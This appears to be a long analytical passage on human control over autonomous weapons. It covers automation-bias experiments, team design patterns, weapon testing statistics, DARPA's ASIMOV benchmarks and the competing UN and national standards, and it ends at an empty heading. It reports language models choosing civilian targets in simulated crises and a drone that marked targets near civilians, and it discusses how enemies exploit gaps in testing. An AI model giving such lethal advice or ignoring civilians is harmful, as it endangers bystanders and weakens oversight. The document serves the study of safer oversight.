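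## Dividing decisions between people and machines

When a commander tells a drone in advance to hold fire in unfamiliar scenes, they divide the decision: she chooses the response, and the drone has to detect when a scene is unfamiliar. Some designers plan such divisions for a human-machine team, in which people and machines share a task and their roles can shift as circumstances change. For example, a drone might fly itself all morning, then hand control to its operator when it comes across something a person should judge.

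### Carrying out a decision and making one

Under van Diggelen and colleagues' rule, humans make all the moral decisions, but machines may carry them out, as a guided torpedo does.

Their wording is stricter than this example suggests, because it rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". Taken literally, that would exclude the torpedo, which affects whether sailors live or die when it steers around a decoy. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to questions that the order leaves open. One test is whether two competent officers with the same order and facts could reasonably disagree about what the order requires. They would agree that the torpedo should steer towards the ship its crew chose, but they might well disagree about whether a boat circling in the distance is a "threat". An uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise threats therefore makes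 a moral decision if it fires on that boat.

A naval mine that explodes at a certain acoustic signature seems to pass this test, but it needs a setting for how close a match has to be, because no ship sounds exactly like a recording. A looser setting will detonate the mine under more warships, and also under more fishing boats with similar engines. People made the moral decision if the designers chose the setting with those fishing boats in mind, but not if it came out of a training process and nobody examined it, even though the mine's instructions appear precise.

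Tighter wording, such as "boats that have fired on the convoy", requires less interpretation, but still some. The rule therefore works better as advice to designers than as a test of which weapons are acceptable. Designers can look for the questions an order leaves open and assign them to a person.

### Deciding early or late

A person can answer those questions before the mission (prior control) or as they come up (real-time control). Prior control gives the person more time to think but relies on older information than real-time control does.

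If a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. At 1,500 metres per second they have about 17 seconds, and the ship's own weapon needs some of that time to respond. This leaves the crew little time to think. The captain can spend an afternoon deciding in advance when to switch on the automatic defences, but cannot know then that an airliner will stray off course on the day they are used.

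According to van Diggelen and colleagues, Dutch-made Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against missiles, can fire automatically, but crews use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The crew makes the moral decision by judging whether the ship is in such a place.

People can also exercise prior control more than once. In a chain of command, a planner, a briefing officer and the soldiers on the mission each adjust the previous order to what they have since learned. A captain could likewise review the automatic defences every hour. A review would not help with an airliner that appeared ten minutes later, but the captain would be working from much newer information than the people who planned the voyage.

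### Team design patterns

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe several reusable ways of dividing moral work, which they call team design patterns. They illustrate some of these patterns with an unarmed drone that searches an area from low altitude and may come across civilians, whose privacy it would invade.

One way to divide decisions is to have the human take over when a moral issue appears. For example, a drone flies itself while an operator watches. If civilians come into view, the operator decides whether the drone should stay low to search thoroughly or climb to give them some privacy. This works only if the operator is paying attention, understands the situation and is ready to take the controls.

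In another arrangement, a human makes the moral decision before the mission, for example by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. The drone follows that instruction throughout the mission. It has to recognise civilians but does not have to weigh their privacy against anything. Several people can share this work. For instance, a lawyer might set a minimum height and a commander might exclude a particular village.

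A combined pattern uses a decision made in advance but also lets a person decide at the last moment. The drone might climb whenever it detects civilians, but its operator could bring it back down if one of them seemed hurt. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that, with armed drones, this pattern may also help protect pilots from the distress of killing people at long range. It could just as easily make that distress worse, because it involves the pilot again immediately before each death.

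The machine can also monitor the situation and alert a person when it detects a moral issue. The operator then does not have to watch a screen constantly, but this works only if the machine detects the issue.

These patterns specify who is supposed to decide, but whether that person does so depends on how people behave when working with machines. Researchers have tested this behavior in several experiments.

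### Soldiers and medics try it out

At TNO, van Diggelen and colleagues asked eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town where a block of flats had exploded. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five dog-like robots searched for victims and gathered intelligence. The robots were unarmed and had abilities the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years.

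Several soldiers said control was important to them, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers responded by adding requirements to limit communication and to keep soldiers aware of where each robot was and what it was doing. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because every update a soldier receives takes some attention.

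The study recorded the impressions of only eight people, so it is better evidence of what designers should look into than of which pattern works best.

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, compared three patterns directly. Seven health professionals had to send patients in a simulated pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each participant first worked alone on 16 patients, and then with a software agent in three ways:

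1. The agent gave advice and the human made every decision.
2. The agent divided the patients between itself and the human, who could change the division.
3. The agent made every decision, using values that the human had given in a questionnaire, and the human could only watch.

Five of the seven participants ranked the advice pattern first, and six ranked the fully autonomous one last. Participants felt in control only when they could affect decisions directly. None felt that setting the agent's values beforehand gave them control, even though some could see that the agent was following those values. Participants also felt least responsible for the patients when the agent decided everything.

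That is a problem for prior control, which van Diggelen and colleagues recommend using as much as possible, because people who don't feel responsible for a machine may not supervise it carefully. But the questionnaire asked participants only whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. Each answer changed a patient's score by just a quarter of a point, on top of a basic score from one to three for the severity of symptoms. A commander who chooses a weapon's targets, area and hours has far more influence and might feel more responsible for the result. The advice pattern also showed that how much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have.

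When the agent's advice differed from their own view, many participants thought they should change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. The agent also offered explanations, partly to help people judge how far to trust it, but participants were too rushed to read most of them. People felt most in control in this pattern, but they still gave way to poor advice.

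### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right half the time.

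People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. This figure understates the adviser's influence, because random suggestions would have matched about half of the first answers. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people changed their answer in almost half of the disagreements.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after an AI suggestion 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The rate alone does not prove this, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible. Better evidence comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent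 as their background in AI increased.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) have since given the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may be the reason, though the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, in conditions very different from a night shift in a command post.

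Kahn and colleagues point out that ignoring a machine can kill people too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule that always favoured the human would have produced the same result.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more explicit by reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or civilian site. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind of site it showed. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and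 they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's input | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people gave way to a humanoid robot in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box in 65.1 per cent.

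Following the robot was more reasonable than these figures suggest, because the participants thought it was better at the task than they were. They rated it 3.78 out of 5 on average and themselves 2.85, and they never found out which answers were right. Operators in a war may also wait days to learn what they hit, or never learn, so they could keep trusting a faulty system for the same reason. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task did not resemble real military targeting, and they say researchers should repeat it with trained personnel.

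Making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice may help, but participants in the study that suggested this had as long as they liked to give a first answer and still abandoned it in most cases where the machine disagreed. If anyone has measured how often a system has been wrong in similar conditions, telling operators that rate might protect them better.

Working with a machine for longer does not remove its influence. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers led to the fewest deaths overall.

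When their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Just over half of the 30 ended up with their original choice. Some may have had good reason to change their minds, because the adviser raised a point they had missed. But if advice changes judgments this easily, the consideration a machine presents last could decide an attack. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time.

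These experiments mostly used simple rules, scripted robots or random suggestions. A language model can also argue for its recommendation, which might make it more persuasive. Drinkall, in whose simulated crises language models chose civilian targets, warns that operators who don't know a model's tendencies may accept its suggestions uncritically. Those tendencies depended more on the model than on where the crisis took place, so the officials who buy a model have some control in advance over the advice operators receive.

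Better machines may make human checking worse. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are mistakes, and an alert operator catches 5 of them. A better machine makes only 2 mistakes, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only 1 mistake in 10. On average, 1.8 mistakes get through instead of 5. Fewer people die by mistake, but the operator has almost no effect on the outcome despite still approving every attack.

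### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave a name to what may happen to that operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, a moral crumple zone leaves someone unfairly blamed.

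One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

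Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that only they were blamed, even though other people had designed the control room and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging.

She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. A team in which the human takes over when something goes wrong has the same weakness, because the machine does the routine work and the human gets little practice before having to take over at the hardest moment.

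Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Designers can apply this before anything goes wrong. For example, if an operator will have ten seconds to stop an attack, designers can test how often trained operators spot a mistake in that time. If they hardly ever do, the operator only makes the system look controlled, and the armed force should either give operators more time or assign responsibility for those attacks to whoever decided to use the weapon in that way.

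### Jamming, speed and numbers

Jammed radio links, fast-moving events and large numbers of machines each affect the patterns in a different way.

| Pattern | Jammed link | Machine speed | Many weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takes over | The operator can neither see the problem nor intervene | The attack may be over before the operator understands it | One person can watch only a few |
| Human decides beforehand | Still works, but on old information | Still works for cases that planners foresaw | Still works, but one bad instruction affects every weapon |
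| Human does both | Only the advance decision remains | Only the advance decision remains | The operator can review some cases but not all |
| Machine calls a human | Nobody answers | The answer may come too late | Calls pile up |

Jamming does the most damage to patterns that depend on contacting a person by radio. A combined pattern is less vulnerable if the advance decision is cautious enough to rely on without the operator. In the surveillance example, a drone that has lost contact would stay high over civilians. If the designers had instead made low flight the default and relied on the operator to correct it, jamming would remove the civilians' only protection.

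High speed can weaken human control even when a person formally approves everything. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as AI systems become more autonomous, the human can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor. The supervisor keeps the authority to decide, but fast and complex operations leave less time for reflection, and the machine ranks and filters the information the supervisor sees. They think that with still more autonomy, human authority has most of its influence earlier, when people design and authorise the system. The essay reports no experiments, but the hurried medics who ignored their agent's explanations behaved much as Annett and Giordano predict.

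Some of this speed is optional. An incoming missile must be intercepted before it hits, but a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American targeting system Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in the war with Iran within minutes, rather than the hours or days this once took. Commanders could use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them.

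If each drone refers two moral questions an hour to an operator, and each question takes two minutes to answer, ten drones will keep the operator busy for 40 minutes of every hour. Twenty drones would require 80 minutes of work an hour, so the operator would have to rush, leave drones waiting or approve some requests without reading them. Even ten drones could overwhelm the operator if they all reached the same village at once.

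Adding operators would help, and so would deciding the most common questions in advance. If a rule about flying over civilians removed half of the questions, one operator could answer those from 20 drones in 40 minutes of each hour. The remaining questions would be the unusual ones, though, and might take longer than two minutes each. An armed force that wants people to answer them properly may have to launch fewer drones than it owns.

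## Testing whether a weapon tracks its commander's reasons

Before a commander launches any of those drones, she needs evidence that it will respond to her reasons. The program that detected snow instead of wolves showed that a good record is not enough. Tracking depends on conditionals like Nozick's, so even after the vessel guarding the convoy has let 50 ferries pass, testers have to find out what it would do if a ferry opened fire or the commander changed the order.

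### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test runs the same scene twice with one morally relevant difference, in either the facts or the order, and checks whether the behaviour changes as it should. Its mirror image changes something irrelevant and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Testers might try these pairs on the convoy vessel:

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The crew of an attacking boat throw their rifles overboard and raise their hands | The vessel stops attacking |
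| The order changes from "destroy boats that attack" to "report boats that attack" | The vessel reports the boat and does not fire |
| The attacking boat is blue instead of grey | No change |
| The order has the same meaning in different words | No change |

A vessel that never fires would pass every mirror-image test, so testers need both kinds of test. They should also count a pair as passed only if the vessel behaves correctly in both versions, because a vessel that spared attackers and fired on people surrendering would change its behaviour every time.

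Changing only one thing in a test can be hard. A crew that throws its rifles overboard also changes the boat's outline, and the vessel might be responding to the outline rather than the surrender. Testers can check by having other crews surrender in different ways. They also have to decide which features are irrelevant in a given setting. Hull colour is usually irrelevant, but it would be evidence of who was aboard if the enemy painted all its boats grey.

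### A car stuck behind a cyclist

*CARE Drive* applied this approach to language models that can interpret images. The models had to decide whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist on a road where a double line forbade it. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway. Because the models can answer differently each time, the researchers ran each set-up 30 times.

GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it never overtook when the prompt did not list human reasons. When the prompt listed 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality and comfort, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs. It overtook in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook when given the list without that instruction.

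The researchers then added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances. They fitted a statistical model to the results, which gave these estimates for GPT-4.1:

| Change from the starting case | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (1.7 seconds from a collision with the oncoming car) | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds from a collision | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
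| A passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| An instruction to explain the decision in a few sentences | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded sensibly to the size of the gap, but a passenger's hurry made it less likely to overtake, which surprised the researchers. The last row amounts to a failed mirror-image test, because the length of the explanation changed the model's decision but has no bearing on whether the car should overtake. The researchers point out that a shorter explanation leaves the model less room to reason, which may be the cause. Even so, a weapon whose choice of target depended on how long a report its operator wanted would still fail to track the commander's reasons.

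These results also come from a favourable set-up, because the researchers first chose the model and prompt that agreed best with the experts. Newer models might respond more consistently.

### What a clean record shows

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

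A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent could be too high for the convoy vessel, because it would wrongly flag about one civilian boat on a passage where it met 990.

Repeating a test can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers run each of 30 scenes ten times, and the software always responds to a scene in the same way, they have 30 independent trials instead of 300. If they see no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

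The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Ten features with two settings each, such as day or night and calm or rough water, produce 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 trials. Testers can run that many in a simulator, but they then have to show that the real weapon behaves like the simulated one.

### An enemy who looks for the gaps

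The arithmetic assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet, but an enemy can make untested situations common. If a certain pattern of tarpaulin made the convoy vessel mistake attackers for fishermen, and 1 boat in 10,000 carried it, a random set of 3,000 trials would miss this fault about 74 per cent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). An enemy who discovered the fault could put the tarpaulin on every boat.

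Deception can even produce a correct result. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building. To stop the soldier from firing, the enemy has taken over the tank's data feed and made it show civilians outside. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. The soldier correctly believes that civilians are there, but would have believed it even if the street had been empty. A tester who looked only at the outcome would record a success. A paired test that kept the false feed but removed the civilians would expose the fault.

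An enemy can also exploit a weapon that works as intended. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that enemies may use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals. If a weapon reliably holds fire near civilians, the enemy has a reason to bring civilians along. Situations that were rare in testing may then become common in battle.

Armed forces can ask a separate team to search for failures as an enemy would. This team will probably find more faults than random trials do. If it finds none, testers cannot estimate a failure rate from that result, because the team did not choose its test scenes at random.

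### Four properties, and what testers can measure

Paired tests show what a system does, but control also depends on the people involved. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system of people and machines should have. The table lists what testers could measure for each.

| Property | Measurable | A matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it | Whether it crosses limits on place, time or number of attacks | Whether those limits are right |
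| People and machines have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities | How often operators correctly predict what the machine will do | Which aspects they need to agree on |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | How often operators stop a bad attack in time | How much responsibility that ability justifies |
| The machine's actions are linked to people who are aware of their responsibility | Whether investigators can find the decisions behind an attack in the records | Whether those people understood what they were deciding |

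Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a yes-or-no test cannot settle whether a system stays inside its moral domain, partly because people disagree about morality. They also want the link between actions and people to work in both directions. People should know they are responsible when they make a decision, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it.

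### Scoring control in cars

Most attempts to measure tracking concern cars. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) offered a first mathematical version of meaningful human control for driving. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues used the philosophical theory behind it to identify a control gap in documented crashes.

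Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues studied Tesla users in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They describe a car as tracking if its behaviour fits people's reasons at four levels: moral (such as respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). Suryana's dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), adds that tracking has to work in every component, from perception to control. The same is true of weapons, since even excellent decision software cannot respond to a crew's surrender if the camera cannot make out their raised hands.

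In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) object that crash reports miss the moment-to-moment interaction between driver and car, and that earlier interviews were not designed to measure control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that steered itself. On every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, the drivers rated how far they felt in control, understood and responsible.

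The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements such as reaction time, but confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt the car understood them better when they had to fight its steering less. Yet the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. Drivers also tended to feel more in control when they reacted more slowly, the opposite of the prediction. The study was small, and it did not test the car's moral domain or whether an investigator could trace an outcome back to a decision.

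### Three measures for military teams

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory trials of military teams. Experienced control is how far people feel in control, which researchers can assess with questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether the people deciding had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. It includes whether those who decide in advance could predict the moral situation accurately enough. Agreement with values is whether the team's behaviour matched its members' values. Researchers can assess this by asking members afterwards whether the decisions were ethically appropriate.

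The simulator drivers show why experienced control is weak evidence by itself. Moral ability is easier to check, for example by comparing what a commander expected a drone to encounter with what it encountered. Asking about values afterwards can mislead, because people may approve of a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

Testers could avoid this by having the commander write down, before she sees what the weapon did, what she would want in both versions of a paired test. Her answers would also give testers a standard for scoring the weapon when experts disagree. Turek, who managed the In the Moment programme on medical triage, says in SpaceWar's *Developing algorithms that make decisions aligned with human experts* that difficult scenarios have no right answer to test against, and that a commander's intent changes between scenarios.

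### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to build a general test. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited bids to develop benchmarks, with autonomous weapons as the test case. The programme, which does not develop weapons, set out to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it, using the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

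DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. By the end, a benchmark should be able to assess 95 per cent of the cases it was meant to cover and return the correct level in 95 per cent of trials despite small variations in the input. These targets concern the quality of the benchmark, so a benchmark could meet both even if every weapon scored poorly on it. Later tests could include enemy deception and orders that create dilemmas under the law of war.

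DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. It lists intent, the rules of engagement and expected harm to civilians as things a benchmark might measure, but leaves bidders to work out how to measure intent. It also asks for "test ports", which give testers access to information inside the software as well as its final decisions. Testers could then tell whether a drone held fire because it recognised a surrender or because it had lost sight of its target.

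Several teams joined. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports a contract for Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. The simulation company Duality AI (2025) announced it was working with two more teams, CoVar and Kitware. The results published by late 2026 include a proposed scoring method and a trial on a simulated drone.

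In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues present a method for scoring the proposed use of a weapon. A score of 0 means that the use is illegal, 1 means that it barely complies with the law, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on bare compliance. Letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians. Arkin and colleagues count the commander's intent among the values that matter, but their initial score does not measure it separately. A weapon could therefore score well while pursuing an objective its commander did not intend. The researchers do not report any test results.

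*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated trial. DARPA funded the work, and the researchers include staff from Kitware and Duality. A drone searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. When only the priority ranking of the targets differed between two runs, the drone searched differently and took a different path. It therefore passed a paired test of one element of an order.

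The drone did much worse at restraint. Across 215 configurations, it was good at recognising both bystanders and military targets, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in easy conditions. It could detect the civilians, but their presence did not make it hold back, much like the drone that filmed a surrender and destroyed the bridge anyway. A test of its recognition software alone would have missed this failure. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

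Failing an easy check can raise a drone's score, because the score for a run depends on the easiest check that the drone passes. A commander who saw only the scores could therefore prefer a run in which the drone failed a check. In one worked example, a drone passes all its checks and scores 30, with 100 per cent confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 while the confidence falls to about 66 per cent.

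Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot establish whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering. They also say that preparing the tests takes a lot of expert labour.

### What operators need to know

A UN group of government experts, quoted by Devitt, concluded in 2018 that operators would need to know a weapon's characteristics and be sure that it suits the place where they will use it. Operators would therefore need separate test results for different conditions, such as no failures in 3,000 trials on open water by day, two failures in 40 trials in heavy rain, and no trials in a harbour.

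Operators also need to know which equipment the test results depend on. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the camera remains, and the drone may have to withdraw. Tests of the complete system are weak evidence of how reliable the camera is alone.

Training can help operators use such information. According to West Point, its cadets have developed scenarios for training software, based on their theory of the knowledge, skills and abilities a commander needs to make lawful and ethical decisions about these weapons.

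### When the weapon changes after approval

An update can make much of this evidence unreliable, because the earlier trials tested different software. Engineers might fix the drone's behaviour near bystanders and accidentally make it worse at recognising a surrender. A quick check could miss the new fault. If the update caused failures in 1 per cent of situations, 50 random trials would include no failures about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Testers can keep a library of paired tests and rerun all of it after each update, but they should also add new scenes, or engineers may tune the software to the old ones.

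A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to test because it may change after every mission. The safest course is to collect what it learns, retrain a copy and test that copy before anyone uses it. This delays the weapon's response to new enemy tactics, so a commander under attack may want to use the untested version immediately.

Evidence can also go out of date when the software stays the same. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes in the relationship between what a system senses and what it is trying to predict. If fishermen in the strait switch to the fast boats that attackers use, speed no longer helps the vessel tell the two groups apart. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also give an example of users changing their behavior, in which drivers start speeding once their car helps with the steering. Operators who have seen a weapon work well for months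 may likewise start sending it into places where nobody has tested it.

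## Is meaningful human control the right standard?

Tests can show how a weapon behaves, but someone still has to decide what behaviour is good enough and how much of the decision-making must be left to people. Governments have argued about this for over a decade, often over the wording. There are now four competing standards, each with different requirements for designers.

### What each standard asks of a designer

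Meaningful human control can be read strictly or more loosely. Article 36 originally asked for control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that such control guarantees human perception and judgment inform the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance". Under the strict reading, a weapons system has to be designed to present each attack to a person who can assess it.

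On the ICRC's looser reading, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of expert talks in Geneva. Designers then have to make those effects predictable. In 2021 the ICRC also recommended that people supervise autonomous weapons, be able to intervene in time, and use them only in settings such as those without civilians.

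The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require manual control. People have to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary between weapons. The designer has to give trained operators controls they can readily understand and clear ways to switch functions on and off.

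"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a compromise from the UN talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- A human within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- People restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning in real time.
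- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Article 36 (2025) thought an earlier version of the draft already contained several core elements of meaningful control. But the draft contains no figures. The ICRC pointed out in Geneva that the draft's measures set no maximum area or time, and argued that states therefore had no reason to weaken them further.

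Meaningful human command, the standard that Hepworth and colleagues prefer, requires the most of a weapon's software. The machine must be able to act on a commander's purpose, priorities and limits, and report back when they no longer fit the situation.

### One swarm, four verdicts

Suppose a commander sends 12 single-use drones to stop a brigade of tanks from crossing a river. The drones may attack any tank in an area of 15 by 20 kilometres for three hours, after which they disarm themselves. In tests they recognised tanks very well, but they cannot tell whether a crew is surrendering. There are a few farms in the area. The enemy jams the radio link soon after launch, so nobody can call the drones back. The commander expected all of this.

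The swarm fails the strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody assesses individual attacks. It probably fails the ICRC's recommendations too. With 300 square kilometres to search, the commander cannot know which tanks will be next to a farmhouse when a drone finds them, and nobody can intervene.

It would probably pass the American standard if senior officials had approved the weapon, since the commander decided how, when, where and why to use it. It would probably also pass the UN draft, partly because of the words "and/or". Drones that disarm themselves after three hours satisfy the measure on deactivation even though nobody can reach them. Sending only 12 also limits the number of engagements. A state could still object that the farms make this the wrong context for so little control.

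Meaningful human command depends instead on whether the drones can act on the purpose of the order. If the bridge collapsed, the brigade could no longer cross. A human subordinate would then reconsider attacking a tank beside a farmhouse, but these drones would attack it anyway.

No court or government has ruled on such a case, so the table gives the most natural reading of each standard.

| Version of the swarm | Meaningful human control (ICRC) | Appropriate human judgment (US) | UN draft of December 2025 | Meaningful human command |
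|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Probably fails | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| The link works and an operator can recall the drones | May pass if the farms are empty | Passes | Passes | May pass if people update the orders |
| Jammed, but the software can weigh the purpose of the order | Probably fails | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Jammed, and hunting soldiers on foot | Fails | May pass | Doubtful, as soldiers are not "military objects" | May pass if the software can recognise surrender |

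Better software changes whether a weapon is judged acceptable only under the standard of meaningful human command. The ICRC gives the most weight to a working radio link. A designer who could afford only one improvement would therefore choose a different one depending on the standard.

### Does control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Critics say that a weapon under constant human control is not autonomous, so requiring control would make armed forces give up the autonomy they wanted. In Geneva, Singapore raised this objection to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It said the proposal contradicted autonomy and was impossible in practice, because air defences may have only seconds to respond to a threat. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" for a similar reason. It thought readers might take the phrase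 to mean ongoing control, whereas people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

Singapore is right about a single interception. But a ship's crew can switch off its missile defence between attacks, for instance when they learn that an airliner is coming. They can act on their judgment for most of the time the system is running, even if they cannot stop a particular shot. The example therefore supports an exception only for the last few seconds before impact.

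The jammed swarm is a better example for the critics, since any rule that requires a way to intervene would forbid its use. Supporters of control can accept this. The rule would still allow other uses of autonomy, such as letting one operator supervise many drones over a working link. A commander who can't use the swarm still has other ways to defend the crossing, though these may put more soldiers at risk.

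Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural". The ICRC's emphasis on effects helps with both problems. It doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon, but approving a plan is not enough if nobody can say what the weapon is likely to hit.

### Command instead of control

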